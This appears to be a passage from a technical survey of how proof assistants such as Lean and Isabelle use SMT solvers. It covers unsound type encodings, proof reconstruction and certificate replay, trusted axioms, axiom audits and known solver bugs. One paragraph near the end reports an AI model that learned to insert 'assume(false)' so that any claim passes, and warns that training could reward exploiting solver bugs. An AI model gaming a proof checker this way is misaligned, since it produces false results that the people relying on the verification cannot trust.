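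Blanchette and colleagues looked for types that a translator could delete safely. Their method builds on monotonicity. A type is monotonic if any interpretation that satisfies the problem can be extended with more elements of that type and still satisfy it. Every infinite type is monotonic, but a one-element type is not, because a second element would violate the axiom that it has only one.

They illustrate the idea with a village in which each monkey owns at least two bananas and no two monkeys share one. Adding bananas never breaks these conditions, so the type of bananas is monotonic. Adding monkeys can break them, because there may not be enough bananas, so the type of monkeys is not monotonic. A translator can therefore delete the type of bananas but keep a guard for monkeys. Suppose a counterexample has three monkeys and eight bananas. It survives the deletion because the untyped version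 needs only eight objects. All eight serve as bananas, and the three that satisfy the monkey guard also serve as monkeys.

No program can recognise every monotonic type, but a simple check finds many. A type is safe to delete if the problem never asserts an equation with a bare variable of that type on one side. The one-element axiom x = unit fails the check, and so does the rule against sharing, which concludes that two monkeys M₁ and M₂ are equal.

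Provers solved fewer problems with earlier sound encodings, and the new encodings removed most of that loss. Blanchette and colleagues took 1,000 problems from ten Isabelle theories, included about 500 premises in each and gave every prover 15 seconds. The table shows how many problems each prover solved.

| Prover | Type arguments (unsound) | Tags everywhere | Guards everywhere | Guards only where needed, with monomorphization |
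|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-Ergo | 218 | 183 | 157 | 313 |
| E | 355 | 261 | 205 | 390 |
| SPASS | 321 | 289 | 163 | 334 |
| Vampire | 396 | 164 | 219 | 405 |
| Z3 | 358 | 253 | 213 | 369 |

The results for type arguments include only proofs that the provers could find again with sound encodings. Part of the gain in the last column comes from monomorphization. Without it, Vampire solved 349 problems with the lighter guards and SPASS solved 296, both fewer than with the unsound encoding.

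Even the new implementation can produce a strange proof. In an example from Blanchette and colleagues, the premise is that the states "on" and "off" differ, and the goal is to prove that two different natural numbers exist. The negated goal is that all natural numbers are equal. Sledgehammer deletes the type of natural numbers because it is known in Isabelle to be infinite. The prover can then substitute "on" and "off" for the two numbers and find a contradiction. The theorem is true, but the proof treats the states of a switch as numbers, and Isabelle cannot reconstruct it. Adding axioms about natural numbers makes a proper proof possible, but the prover may still find the improper one first.

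### The guards CoqHammer omits

CoqHammer's developers kept an unsound translation on purpose. When a problem contains an unnamed function, such as the one that sends x to x + 1, CoqHammer gives it a name F and adds an axiom that defines F. This axiom should apply only when x has the right type, but CoqHammer leaves out that condition. Czajka and Kaliszyk report that leaving it out slightly improves the provers' success rate and has no significant effect on how many proofs can be reconstructed.

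An unguarded definition is often harmless, because it usually does not matter what F does to objects outside its type. It can become dangerous together with functional extensionality, the axiom that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. Two functions on the one-element type show how. Let F return its input and let G always return the single element, unit. Without guards, their definitions are:

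∀x. F x = x

∀x. G x = unit

On the one-element type, F and G give the same result, so extensionality makes them equal. But the definitions apply to every object, so for any x at all:

x = F x = G x = unit

Functional extensionality can again make all objects equal when the translation omits guards. Czajka and Kaliszyk warn that a problem with functional extensionality may contain a contradiction that provers can easily find, and CoqHammer has an option that restores the guards.

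They never omit the guards in definitions by cases, where the danger is more direct. Suppose a type has the single element c₀ and a function F returns c₀ in its only case. The unguarded axiom would be:

∀x. x = c₀ ∧ F x = c₀

Any two objects known to be different would then give a contradiction.

CoqHammer also drops Rocq's universe constraints, the rules that stop a type from containing itself, and adds the axiom T(Type, Type), which makes the type of all types a member of itself. This is a known source of paradoxes. Czajka and Kaliszyk consider it safe in practice because provers are too weak to exploit it, and CoqHammer filters out the proofs of paradoxes in Rocq's standard library.

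The argument is weaker when someone uses the translation to check a finished proof. A long proof contains its own lemmas, and one of them could include most of the derivation of a paradox. Rocq would accept such a lemma if its universe rules blocked the rest of the derivation, but the translated version would lack those rules, so a prover could complete it. A filter for known library theorems would not recognise the lemma, and today's provers are stronger than those of 2018.

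### Encodings written by users

The crush tool lets users send lookup tables to the solver as arrays, but leaves them responsible for making sure the encoding preserves the tables' meaning. It rejects a rule that tries to read an array entry from an integer, but it does not check whether the Lean operations for reading and writing table entries behave like the solver's array operations.

He and colleagues give an example of what the user should verify: after writing value v at key k, reading k should return v. That law alone is not enough. Suppose the Lean type stores the current values together with a log of every write. Reading still works as required. Now take this claim about a table m:

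set(set(m, k, 1), k, 2) = set(m, k, 2)

In Lean the claim is false, and every table m is a counterexample, because the log on the left has one more entry. An SMT-LIB array has no place for the log, and SMT-LIB treats two arrays as equal if they have the same value at every index, so the solver proves the claim.

### Why the errors stay silent

In each of the unsound cases above, the solver correctly answers the problem it receives. The file is syntactically valid SMT-LIB or TPTP, every sort matches, and the formulas are unsatisfiable. Checking the solver's certificate would not reveal the translation error, because the certificate would be a valid refutation of the wrong formulas. Running a second solver on the same file would not help either, since it should also answer "unsatisfiable".

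A person could find the error by comparing the file with the original theorem, but hardly anyone does this when the file has hundreds of premises. The translator also adds its own axioms and renames many symbols, so a missing guard in one formula is easy to overlook.

Errors that lose proofs are more likely to be noticed than errors that produce false ones, because users complain when a tool fails on an easy theorem, while a false success looks just like a real one. Sledgehammer's users noticed the unsound encoding because Isabelle tried to rebuild each proof and often failed. If Sledgehammer had accepted the provers' answers without rebuilding the proofs, it would have counted those failures as proved theorems. Blanchette and colleagues report that type errors caused a large share of the failures before the new encodings. They add that unsound proofs often hide sound ones, since a prover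 can stop at the first contradiction it finds.

Some of these errors can be detected without a kernel. One test is to remove the goal and use the solver to check whether the library premises alone are unsatisfiable. This could expose the unguarded claim that every integer is at least 0, or the axiom that makes all objects equal. It would miss the wrong subtraction and the non-empty version of `Fin n`, because neither makes the premises contradictory. If the solver runs out of time, the test is inconclusive.

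Another test is to repeat the proof with a different encoding. When Blanchette and colleagues evaluated the unsound encodings, they reran the prover with sound encodings on the premises that a proof had used. Their check rejected a few sound proofs too. Repeating the proof also can't catch a mistake that both encodings share, such as a wrong subtraction rule that the translator applies before it encodes the types.

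Developers can test for that kind of mistake by sending the translator statements they know to be false. For example, the claim that x − y + y = x for all natural numbers would expose the wrong subtraction rule. Such tests find only the errors that developers think to look for, and each user-written encoding needs new tests.

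## How does a solver's answer become a proof that the kernel checks?

Because the kernel checks a reconstructed proof against the original statement, a wrong translation makes reconstruction fail instead of producing a false theorem.

If the translator uses integer subtraction, a solver proves the earlier false claim that x − y + y = x for all natural numbers. A tool can use the solver's certificate to build a Lean proof that x − y + y = x for all integers. To extend this proof to natural numbers, the tool must show that subtracting before converting to integers gives the same result as subtracting after. The tool cannot prove this because it is false: for x = 2 and y = 3, subtracting first gives 0 and converting first gives −1.

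A correct kernel would reject a bad proof even if a bug led the tool to submit it, so the reconstruction code, like the solver and the translator, stays outside the trusted base. A failed reconstruction is harder to interpret because, as Böhme's *Proof Reconstruction for Z3 in Isabelle/HOL* notes, the certificate may be invalid or the reconstruction code may have a bug.

### Searching again with the solver's premises

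The simplest method, which CoqHammer uses, takes only a list of premises from the solver. The solver can report an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the assertions that is contradictory on its own. The tool looks up the library theorem behind each assertion in the core, then gives those theorems and the original goal to a prover inside the proof assistant.

*Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, by Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, describes how Sledgehammer runs several solvers in parallel and requests a core from each one that succeeds. Isabelle's built-in tactics then try to prove the goal from the core, and Sledgehammer requests a certificate only if they fail.

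The Lean tool crush searches in a similar way. It first tries tactics such as `omega` and `grind`, which is modelled on SMT solvers. If they fail, crush looks for a lemma that users have marked for this purpose and whose conclusion matches the goal. It then tries to prove the lemma's premises by the same procedure, down to a fixed depth.

This method works even when the solver cannot write a certificate, and the finished proof no longer depends on the solver. This makes the proof easier to maintain, because SMT solvers are unstable. Clune, Barbosa and Avigad (2026), in *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction*, note that even renaming a variable can break a proof. However, the internal prover has to find the whole proof again, and it is usually weaker than the external solver.

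### Replaying the certificate

Each step in a certificate gives a conclusion, the name of a rule and the earlier steps it uses. The last conclusion is "false". A replay tool proves each conclusion in turn inside the proof assistant.

The tool must also match the certificate's assumptions with the original premises. This check would expose the missing guard from the previous section. The certificate would assume that every integer is at least 0, but Lean has only the theorem that every natural number is at least 0, so the tool could not justify the assumption even if every later step were correct.

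Böhme's early replay tool for Z3 had to handle only 38 rules, but some were very broad. The `rewrite` rule covered any simplification, and `th-lemma` covered any fact about arithmetic or arrays. The certificate did not identify the theory involved, so Isabelle had to try one procedure after another. Z3 solved 495 of the 500 test problems, and Isabelle rebuilt 300 of the proofs. Rebuilding took on average between 6.5 and 558 times as long as solving, depending on the type of problem. Replay also helped test Z3, because Böhme traced 27 failures to bugs in the way it wrote its proofs.

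Newer formats have more detailed steps. Alethe, which began as the format of the SMT solver veriT, has 103 rules. The Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), cvc5's own format, has more than 662. The two formats divide the reasoning differently. For example, CPC has a rule that concludes B from A and "A implies B". Alethe lacks this rule, so the solver first rewrites "A implies B" as "not A, or B" and then uses a rule called resolution, which cancels A against "not A" and leaves B.

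Isabelle could already replay Alethe proofs, so Lachnitt and colleagues extended cvc5 to produce them. They hoped to reuse Isabelle's code unchanged, but it matched veriT's output more closely than it matched the Alethe standard. For example, it could not replay reasoning about exclusive or, which veriT never produced. They rewrote much of the code and added rules to Alethe where a single CPC step would have needed too many Alethe steps.

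The main burden of replay is maintenance. cvc5 has hundreds of small simplification rules, and its developers change them often. To keep up, Lachnitt and colleagues use a tool that automatically turns descriptions of these rules into Isabelle lemmas.

### How Lean-SMT rebuilds a step

Lean-SMT replays CPC certificates. When it simplifies the user's goal F into a goal F′ for the solver, it keeps a Lean proof that F′ implies F. If cvc5 succeeds, Lean-SMT builds a proof of F′ from the certificate, combines the two proofs, and submits the result to the kernel as a proof of F.

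Lean-SMT supports about 200 of the 662 rules. Mohamed and colleagues chose these to cover the most common Lean goals. Many of the others concern theories that Lean-SMT does not yet handle, such as strings and bit-vectors.

For 163 rules, Lean-SMT applies a theorem that its developers have already proved in Lean. One such rule is about products of real numbers. It states that

xy ≤ bx + ay − ab

holds exactly when x ≤ a and y ≥ b, or x ≥ a and y ≤ b. To see why, move everything to the left, which gives (x − a)(y − b) ≤ 0. The theorem covers every use of the rule, so Lean-SMT only has to fill in x, y, a and b.

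Another 37 rules each vary too much to state conveniently as a single theorem, so Lean-SMT runs a tactic for each. For example, the rule for adding inequalities accepts any number of them, each with <, ≤ or =, and can mix integer and real inequalities. The tactic adds them two at a time, converting integers to reals where necessary and choosing one of nine lemmas based on the two relations.

Lean-SMT handles the remaining five rules, which involve heavy computation, by reflection, which means running a program that has been proved correct in Lean. For example, cvc5 may claim that two long arithmetic expressions are equal. The program expands both into sums of terms in a standard order. A theorem about the program guarantees that the expressions are equal if the sums are identical, so the kernel only has to run the program and compare the results. The proof of correctness took about 70 theorems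 and 620 lines of Lean. Lean can also run the comparison as compiled code, which was up to 25 times as fast on very large expressions, but then the reader must also trust the compiler for that step.

When Lean-SMT cannot rebuild a step, it leaves it as a goal for the user to prove by hand. Finished proofs often rely on the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, because SMT-LIB's logic is classical.

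### Steps that need an element

Replay stops an error about empty types in the earlier example, the false claim that if everything in a type A has property P, then something in A has P. To reach a contradiction, the solver picks an element c of A and derives both "c has P" and "c does not have P". During replay, Lean-SMT searches for a proof that A has an element, finds none and stops. If the theorem had assumed that A is non-empty, this step would have succeeded.

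This precaution also blocks some true theorems. Clune and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis "some x in A has P, or True". Their tool must name x before it calls the solver, but the hypothesis is true even when A is empty, so there may be no x to name. They regard this as an inherent limit of translating Lean into SMT-LIB.

Šinkarovs and Rawson (2026) face the same problem when they translate Vampire's proofs into the proof assistant Agda. Their program looks for a variable or constant of the required type. In the rare cases where there is none, it leaves a gap for the user to fill.

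### A checker proved correct inside the assistant

SMTCoq, a tool for Rocq, uses a certificate checker written as a Rocq program. Its developers proved once that if the checker accepts a certificate for a formula, the formula is true, so SMTCoq does not build a separate proof for each step.

To use the theorem, SMTCoq represents the user's goal as data that the checker can read. Rocq's kernel then runs the checker on this data and the certificate. If the result is "accepted", the theorem proves the formula that the data represents, and the kernel checks that this formula is the user's goal. A wrong representation would fail this check. Reflection in Lean-SMT works the same way, but SMTCoq applies it to the whole certificate.

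The resulting proofs are compact and quick to check if the kernel runs programs efficiently. Mohamed and colleagues write that Rocq, unlike Lean, was designed to do this, which was one of their reasons for choosing replay. Their other reason was that replay is easier to adapt. When a certificate format changes, SMTCoq's developers have to prove the checker correct again, whereas the developers of a replay tool only have to change the code for the affected rule. According to He and colleagues, SMTCoq is meant for "for all" statements in the theories it supports, while their own tool, crush, also handles "there exists" and functions passed as arguments.

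### Holes in certificates

A hole is a certificate step that lacks the detail needed to check it efficiently. Two Alethe rules count as holes. A solver uses `hole` when no other rule fits, and `lia_generic` when it includes a fact about integer inequalities without a justification.

A certificate could consist of the assumptions followed by a single hole that concludes "false". A checker that skipped holes in normal use would accept it even if the original formulas were satisfiable, so a checker has to report any holes or prove the missing steps itself. Lachnitt and colleagues deliberately produce something similar when they test individual rules. Their tool cuts one step out of a long certificate and adds a hole that leads from it to "false", because every Alethe certificate must end in "false". Isabelle skips the added hole during the test.

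A proof assistant's kernel needs a proof of every step, so any hole in the solver's proof has to be filled. Isabelle tries to do this by search, and Lachnitt and colleagues report that many failed reconstructions run out of time on holes or on other steps that are slow to check. If a Lean user puts `sorry` in place of the missing proof, it shows up in the theorem's list of axioms.

### How often replay succeeds

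Mohamed and colleagues tested Lean-SMT on 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer generated from Isabelle and on 24,817 SMT-LIB benchmarks. They compared it with SMTCoq and with Ethos, a separate CPC checker written in C++. A proof counts as checked if every step that is not a hole passes.

| Problems | Solver and checker | Proofs found | Checked | Checked, without holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | cvc5 with Lean-SMT | 2,868 | 2,866 | 2,847 |
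| Sledgehammer | veriT with Isabelle | 2,211 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| SMT-LIB | cvc5 with Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| SMT-LIB | cvc5 with Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| SMT-LIB | veriT with SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

On the Sledgehammer problems, Lean-SMT rebuilt over 99% of cvc5's proofs without holes, and 98% of the replays took less than a second. These problems came from Isabelle, so the result provides little evidence of how well Lean-SMT translates Lean's dependent types.

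On the SMT-LIB problems, Lean-SMT checked 71% of the proofs, or 65% without holes. Ethos checked 98%, but only 84% without holes, so holes account for part of its lead. SMT-LIB problems differ from those that proof assistants generate. For example, Lachnitt and colleagues mention that SMT-LIB problems often contain huge nested conjunctions. Lean's kernel has no built-in support for arrays, which slows replay, though Lean-SMT usually took less than ten times as long as Ethos.

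SMTCoq accepted all 4,178 proofs it received, but it can only read the output of veriT versions up to 2016. These proofs were all for problems without quantifiers, the kind SMTCoq was built for. Lean-SMT checked 4,869 proofs without holes on such problems, so SMTCoq was not far behind. In this test SMTCoq ran as an OCaml program extracted from the Rocq code, so the extraction had to be trusted as well.

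Isabelle can rebuild nearly all of cvc5's certificates if it has enough time. On the same 5,000 goals, with up to 1,024 premises each, cvc5 produced 2,924 Alethe certificates and Isabelle rebuilt 2,906 of them. veriT produced 2,607, and Isabelle rebuilt 2,560. But on problems that both solvers had solved, cvc5's certificates took longer to rebuild, 1.3 seconds on average against 0.33 for veriT's.

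The extra time mattered in a test closer to everyday use, which limited solving and replay to 10 seconds in total. Sledgehammer used certificates for 267 goals from Isabelle's HOL Library. Replay succeeded on 257 with veriT, 243 with cvc5 and 119 with Z3, but cvc5's successes included four of the eight goals on which replay failed with both other solvers.

### Vampire's proofs in Lean and Agda

First-order provers can also supply proofs for replay. Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) extended Vampire to write its proofs as Lean files, with one theorem for each inference. Vampire also records which values it substituted for the variables, so Lean can skip most of the search.

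They illustrate this with the theorem that a group is commutative if every element is its own inverse. Near the end of the proof, Vampire has derived two equations that hold for all x and y:

y(xy) = x

x(xy) = y

Substituting y for x and xy for y in the second equation gives y(y(xy)) = xy. By the first equation, y(xy) = x, so yx = xy. Given this substitution, `grind` can prove the step.

Lean accepted 3,785 of 3,860 proofs (98%) for problems already in the clause form that Vampire works with. It accepted 3,296 of 3,897 (85%) for the other problems, where Lean also has to check the conversion to clause form, in which Vampire introduces names for objects that are only stated to exist. Most failures were timeouts after 300 seconds. Bodingbauer and colleagues have written tactics for only a small fraction of Vampire's roughly 200 inference rules and use the Lean prover Duper for the rest. Some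 Vampire proofs also end with a call to a SAT solver, which handles pure true/false reasoning. Lean verifies that part with a special checker, which users have to trust in addition to the kernel.

Agda poses a further difficulty because its logic is constructive. Vampire proves every goal G by refuting "not G", but in Agda such a refutation does not in general prove G. Šinkarovs and Rawson therefore restrict their tool to statements of the form "if R₁ and R₂ and so on, then R", where each R is a simple statement such as an equation. For these statements, they found a short way to turn a refutation into a direct proof.

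Vampire's negated goal can be read as "G implies false". The tool replaces "false" with G throughout the proof. The negated goal becomes "G implies G", which is trivially true, and the last line changes from "false" to G. The other steps remain valid because Vampire's rules only copy "false" from one line to the next. Agda then checks the result, so an error in the translation cannot produce a false theorem. The tool automatically proved properties of complex numbers and roots of unity that had taken an experienced Agda developer about two days to prove.

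### How crush combines search and replay

crush can either search again from the unsatisfiable core or replay an Alethe certificate. In the test on 754 verification conditions, where cvc5 settled 709, crush needed both methods to reach its 693 kernel-checked proofs. Replay alone produced only 241, so the other 452 depended on searching again.

Replay failed mainly because cvc5 had not written a certificate. cvc5 can reason about arrays, for example, but cannot yet express that reasoning in Alethe, and two of the four test suites use arrays. Only one failure came from a certificate that crush could not read. It contained an expression that picks an element from a set, and crush could not prove that the set was non-empty.

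The table of failures that He and colleagues give lists 432 failures of replay alone and 16 failures of the combined method, each out of 503 conditions. The 16 agrees with the other results, since 709 − 693 = 16, but the total of 503 does not. If 432 of 503 replays had failed, 71 would have succeeded, not 241. If the correct total is 709, then 468 replays failed, and the table omits 36 of them. The paper does not explain the 503, while the totals of 709 and 693 match the sums over the four test suites. On those totals, missing certificates account for 431 of 468 replay failures, or 92%.

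In 11 of the 16 cases where the combined method failed, cvc5 wrote no certificate and the search found no proof. In three cases, a tactic failed during replay, and in the other two, Lean reached its computation limit.

On the same conditions, Lean-SMT obtained 431 kernel-checked proofs. It may have done better than crush's replay of Alethe because it reads cvc5's native CPC format. Lean's own automation, `grind`, proved 641 without an external solver. crush's combined method proved the most conditions of the tools that produced kernel-checked proofs, but only 52 more than `grind`.

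### Using the solver's intermediate results as hints

Clune and colleagues developed a method that falls between searching for a proof again and replaying the solver's proof in full. Their Lean tool, QuerySMT, takes the premises that cvc5 used and some of the facts that cvc5 derived. It writes each of these derived facts, called hints, into a proof script as an intermediate claim. `grind` proves the hints, and Duper uses them to prove the goal. The user can read and edit the finished script, which no longer calls cvc5.

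In one of their examples, a function f from integers to integers never takes the same value twice, and it has a smallest value at some point a. The goal is to find a point where f is strictly smaller than everywhere else. If a were not such a point, there would be another point b with f(b) ≤ f(a). One of cvc5's hints is a fact about whole numbers:

if f(a) − f(b) ≥ 0, then f(a) = f(b) or f(a) − f(b) ≥ 1

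The difference cannot be 1 or more, because f(a) is the smallest value. So f(a) = f(b), which contradicts the assumption that f never repeats a value. `grind` and Duper can complete this proof together, but neither can alone, because Duper cannot prove the hints and `grind` cannot finish the proof even with them.

QuerySMT has to translate the hints back into Lean, but the translation to SMT-LIB loses some type information. Lean's natural numbers and integers both become integers in SMT-LIB, so a hint may apply a function on natural numbers to n − m, which could be negative. QuerySMT reads the subtraction as integer subtraction and gives the function the absolute value of the result. Clune and colleagues show that this is safe, because the translated problem does not constrain the function's values at negative numbers.

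They tested the tools on 9,904 theorems from Lean's libraries, with a limit of 30 seconds each.

| Method | Integers (2,058 theorems) | Natural numbers (3,270) | Lists (4,576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-auto with cvc5, answer trusted | 1,137 | 1,486 | 891 |
| QuerySMT | 840 | 892 | 749 |
| QuerySMT without hints | 472 | 627 | 708 |
| Lean-SMT | 333 | 35 | 445 |

The hints helped most with numbers, for which cvc5 has built-in support that Duper lacks. They made little difference for lists, perhaps because many theorems about lists need induction, which cvc5 does not use by default. Lean-SMT scored low on natural numbers because it lacks support for that type, not because of a limit in replay itself.

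QuerySMT's figures are somewhat generous because a theorem counts as solved if Duper proves it from the hints, even if `grind` cannot prove all the hints. `grind` failed to prove all the hints for 499 of the 9,904 theorems, often because there were too many to handle within the time limit.

The share of results lost by requiring a kernel-checked proof thus varies widely. crush lost about 2% of cvc5's results on its verification conditions. On the library theorems, QuerySMT's total was 29% below the total for trusted answers, and Lean-SMT's was 77% below.

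## What is trusted when a solver's answer is accepted without such a proof?

Skipping reconstruction keeps the results that reconstruction would lose, such as the 16 verification conditions that crush settled but could not prove in Lean. The kernel still needs a proof before it accepts a theorem, though, and the answer "unsatisfiable" is not one. Tools get round this by giving the kernel an axiom. The simplest axiom that would do the job takes one line of Lean:

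```
axiom trustSolver (P : Prop) : P
```

This axiom declares every proposition P true, including 0 = 1. Its safety depends entirely on the tool's code, which applies it only to goals whose translations the solver has proved. The kernel cannot check whether the tool has done this.

### Tools that stop at the solver's answer

With Lean-auto and the trusted mode of crush, the user has to trust both the translator and the solver. When Z3, cvc5 or Zipperposition finds a proof, Lean-auto marks the goal as solved and, as Qian and colleagues explain, prints a warning that the prover's output is being trusted. The trusted mode of crush closes the goal with an axiom.

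Blaster, which sends Lean goals to Z3, leaves even more unchecked. Its developers want to verify smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Cardano blockchain. According to Input Output's *Blaster* documentation, the tool simplifies the goal, then translates whatever remains and calls Z3. If the goal is found valid, Blaster ends the proof with `admit`, which has the same effect as `sorry`. Soulat (2025), one of the developers, confirmed in *Building an SMT backend for Lean4* that Blaster checks neither the simplification nor the solver's answer, and wrote that the team was working on reconstruction for both.

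The simplification matters because it can finish a proof by itself. One of its rules replaces (m × n) / m by n when m is known to be nonzero. Suppose a bug made Blaster skip that condition. The claim that (m × n) / m = n for all natural numbers would then simplify to "true", although it fails for m = 0 and n = 5, where Lean computes 0 / 0 = 0. Z3 would never run, so there would be no solver file or certificate to check.

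A Blaster proof can still contain steps that the kernel checks. Blaster does not attempt induction, so users call Lean's `induction` tactic first and then apply Blaster to each case. The kernel checks that the cases together prove the theorem, but accepts each case without proof.

Isabelle's counterpart to these axioms is the oracle, a registered function that can create a theorem without using Isabelle's inference rules. Isabelle attaches the oracle's name to the theorem and to everything derived from it. Isabelle's `smt` method normally replays the solver's certificate, but has an option to accept the answer through an oracle instead.

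### Lean tactics that trust compiled code

Some tactics within Lean require similar trust. Lean's kernel can evaluate a program, for example to test whether a number is prime, but slowly. `decide +native` instead compiles the program to machine code, runs it and records the result as an axiom. For goals about bit-vectors, `bv_decide` calls an external SAT solver and checks its certificate with a program that has a correctness proof in Lean. This check removes the need to trust the SAT solver, but it runs as compiled code, so the user must trust Lean's compiler.

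Besides the compiler, we also have to trust any replacement functions the program uses. A Lean library author can use the attribute `implemented_by` to replace a function with a faster version when the program runs, and Lean does not check that the two versions agree. Suppose the definition of f returns 0 and its replacement returns 1. The compiled program computes f = 1, and the tactic turns this into an axiom. The kernel uses the definition, so it can prove f = 0, and the two facts together prove 0 = 1.

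The Lean Language Reference describes tactics such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy, because the compiler and the standard library's replacement implementations are fixed and vetted. It does not describe using native evaluation directly in the same way, because an author could deliberately add a bad replacement.

The methods compare as follows. The middle column gives what appears in Lean's list of axioms or, for Isabelle, in its list of oracles.

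| Method | Entry in the list | Added to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-auto with Z3, cvc5 or Zipperposition | An axiom for trusted answers | Translator and solver |
| crush in trusted mode | An axiom for trusted answers | Translator, users' encodings and solver |
| Blaster | `sorryAx`, as for an unfinished proof | Simplifier, translator and Z3 |
| Isabelle's `smt` with an oracle | The oracle's name | Translator and solver |
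| `decide +native`, `bv_decide` | One axiom per computation | Lean's compiler and any replaced functions |

### What an axiom audit can and cannot show

A reader who looks only at the theorem in an editor can miss all of this, because Lean displays two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof cites a lemma that contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by the lemmas it cites. The list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

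Suppose a tool uses the axiom `trustSolver` and has the wrong rule for subtraction described earlier. It proves two theorems about natural numbers. The first, `sum_zero`, is the true statement that x + y = 0 implies x = 0. The second, `sub_add_back`, is the false statement that x − y + y = x. The audit would look like this:

```
'sum_zero' depends on axioms: [trustSolver]
'sub_add_back' depends on axioms: [trustSolver]
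```

The two entries are identical. They show that something went unproved, but not which formulas the solver received or whether those formulas had the right meaning. The list also omits the solver's name, version and settings. It does not show that a solver ran, because anyone who can edit the file can apply `trustSolver` by hand.

Blaster's entry is even less informative because `admit` produces `sorryAx`, so a goal that Z3 has proved looks the same as one that nobody has attempted. In Isabelle, the oracle's name at least distinguishes the two.

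Lean's developers have made the audit more precise for compiled code. Up to version 4.28, every use of native evaluation appeared as the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each computation has its own axiom with `_native` in the name, so a reader can see which results are assumed without proof. A solver tool could do the same by adding a separate axiom for each goal, stating only that goal. The reader could then examine each statement or try to prove it another way. This would also prevent anyone from using the axiom for a different goal, though it would not show that the translation was right.

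A cautious recipient can refuse all such proofs automatically. Lean's tool `comparator`, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement, rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list. LeanParanoia, another audit tool, reports the reason for a rejection. Its example output on Reservoir, for a theorem proved by native evaluation, names two disallowed axioms and flags the use of compiled code. This policy rejects correct solver results along with wrong ones, since the audit cannot tell them apart.

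### How often solvers are wrong

An SMT solver is a large program, and people have found errors in all the well-known ones. Much of the evidence comes from fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. If two solvers disagree about whether a formula is satisfiable, at least one has a soundness bug. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that fuzzers have found dozens of these bugs, most of them in Z3.

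Only a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer can produce a false theorem, but bug counts often also include wrong "satisfiable" answers, crashes and other faults.

In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used a language model to read solver documentation and write programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their fuzzer inserts these pieces into the structure of existing test problems and compares the solvers' answers. It led to 45 bug reports for Z3 and cvc5, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. One bug made cvc5 reject a valid interpretation of a formula about sequences, a data type for which cvc5 has its own extended operations. Sun and colleagues argue that such extensions need their own tests because fuzzers designed for older features do not test them adequately.

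A more general fuzzer, described in *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), tested compilers, databases and solvers for six months and produced 20 bug reports each for Z3 and cvc5. One of the Z3 bugs was a wrong "satisfiable" answer for a formula that combined integer arithmetic with the cosine function, a combination few proofs would need.

The error in cvc5's finite-field procedure is more worrying because it appeared in ordinary use. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a team came across it while testing a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let one party prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Such programs often write numbers in binary, so cvc5 looks for sums of this form:

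b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + …

If there are n terms and every b is 0 or 1, the sum is at most 2ⁿ − 1. An equation that sets it to 2ⁿ or more is then impossible. cvc5 applied this rule without first checking that every b was 0 or 1. The team reduced the failure to a single equation over a large finite field:

2w₀ + w₁ = 4

One solution is w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4. cvc5 treated the left side as a two-bit number, which cannot exceed 3, and returned "unsatisfiable". The fix moved six lines of code, and the cvc5 developers merged it on 27 February 2026. Before then, a tool that relied on cvc5's result could have accepted the false theorem that 2x + y never equals 4 in this field, even if the translation was correct.

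Philipp reported more wrong answers in November 2026. In its default configuration, Z3 answered "unsatisfiable" for a problem that required a finite set B to be a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, to contain 0, and to satisfy |B ∪ B| = 4. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions.

Two bit-vector solvers, Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1, misread `let` expressions in the SMT-LIB input language. A `let` can define several names at once, and the definition of one name must not use the new meaning of another. Suppose x already stands for 5, and a `let` redefines x as 1 and defines y as x. Under the standard, y is 5, but these solvers would make it 1. They could therefore answer "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable file, even though the translator's output was correct. Bitwuzla 0.10.0 fixes the error.

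None of these results gives the probability that a particular answer is wrong. Fuzzers look for unusual formulas and count distinct bugs, not the share of everyday answers that are false. That share may be tiny for a person who writes ordinary goals, but an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may try thousands of variants and keep whatever passes. Philipp cites a system whose model learned to insert `assume(false)`, which makes any claim provable. Training could reward exploiting a solver bug in the same way.

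Running a second solver on the same file can catch errors in the first solver, but not errors in the translation. A solver without cvc5's faulty rule would have found w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4. The two solvers could still share a mistake, as Boolector and Bitwuzla did with `let`.

Proof assistants have bugs too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued in *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026) that each layer in the stack can fail. In July, a missing check in how Lean's kernel handled certain type definitions allowed a proof of a false statement. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture built on this bug also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Avoiding solvers therefore does not remove all risk, but trusting a solver's answer means trusting the solver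 and the translator as well as the kernel.

### Checking the certificate outside the proof assistant

A user can avoid trusting the solver without reconstructing the proof in Lean. Ethos checks cvc5's certificates in the CPC format, and Carcara checks those in Alethe. Both are much simpler than a solver because they check a finished proof instead of searching for one. If the certificate has no unproved steps and the checker is correct, the formulas in it are contradictory. In the finite-field example, no valid certificate could exist, so the wrong answer would have failed this check.

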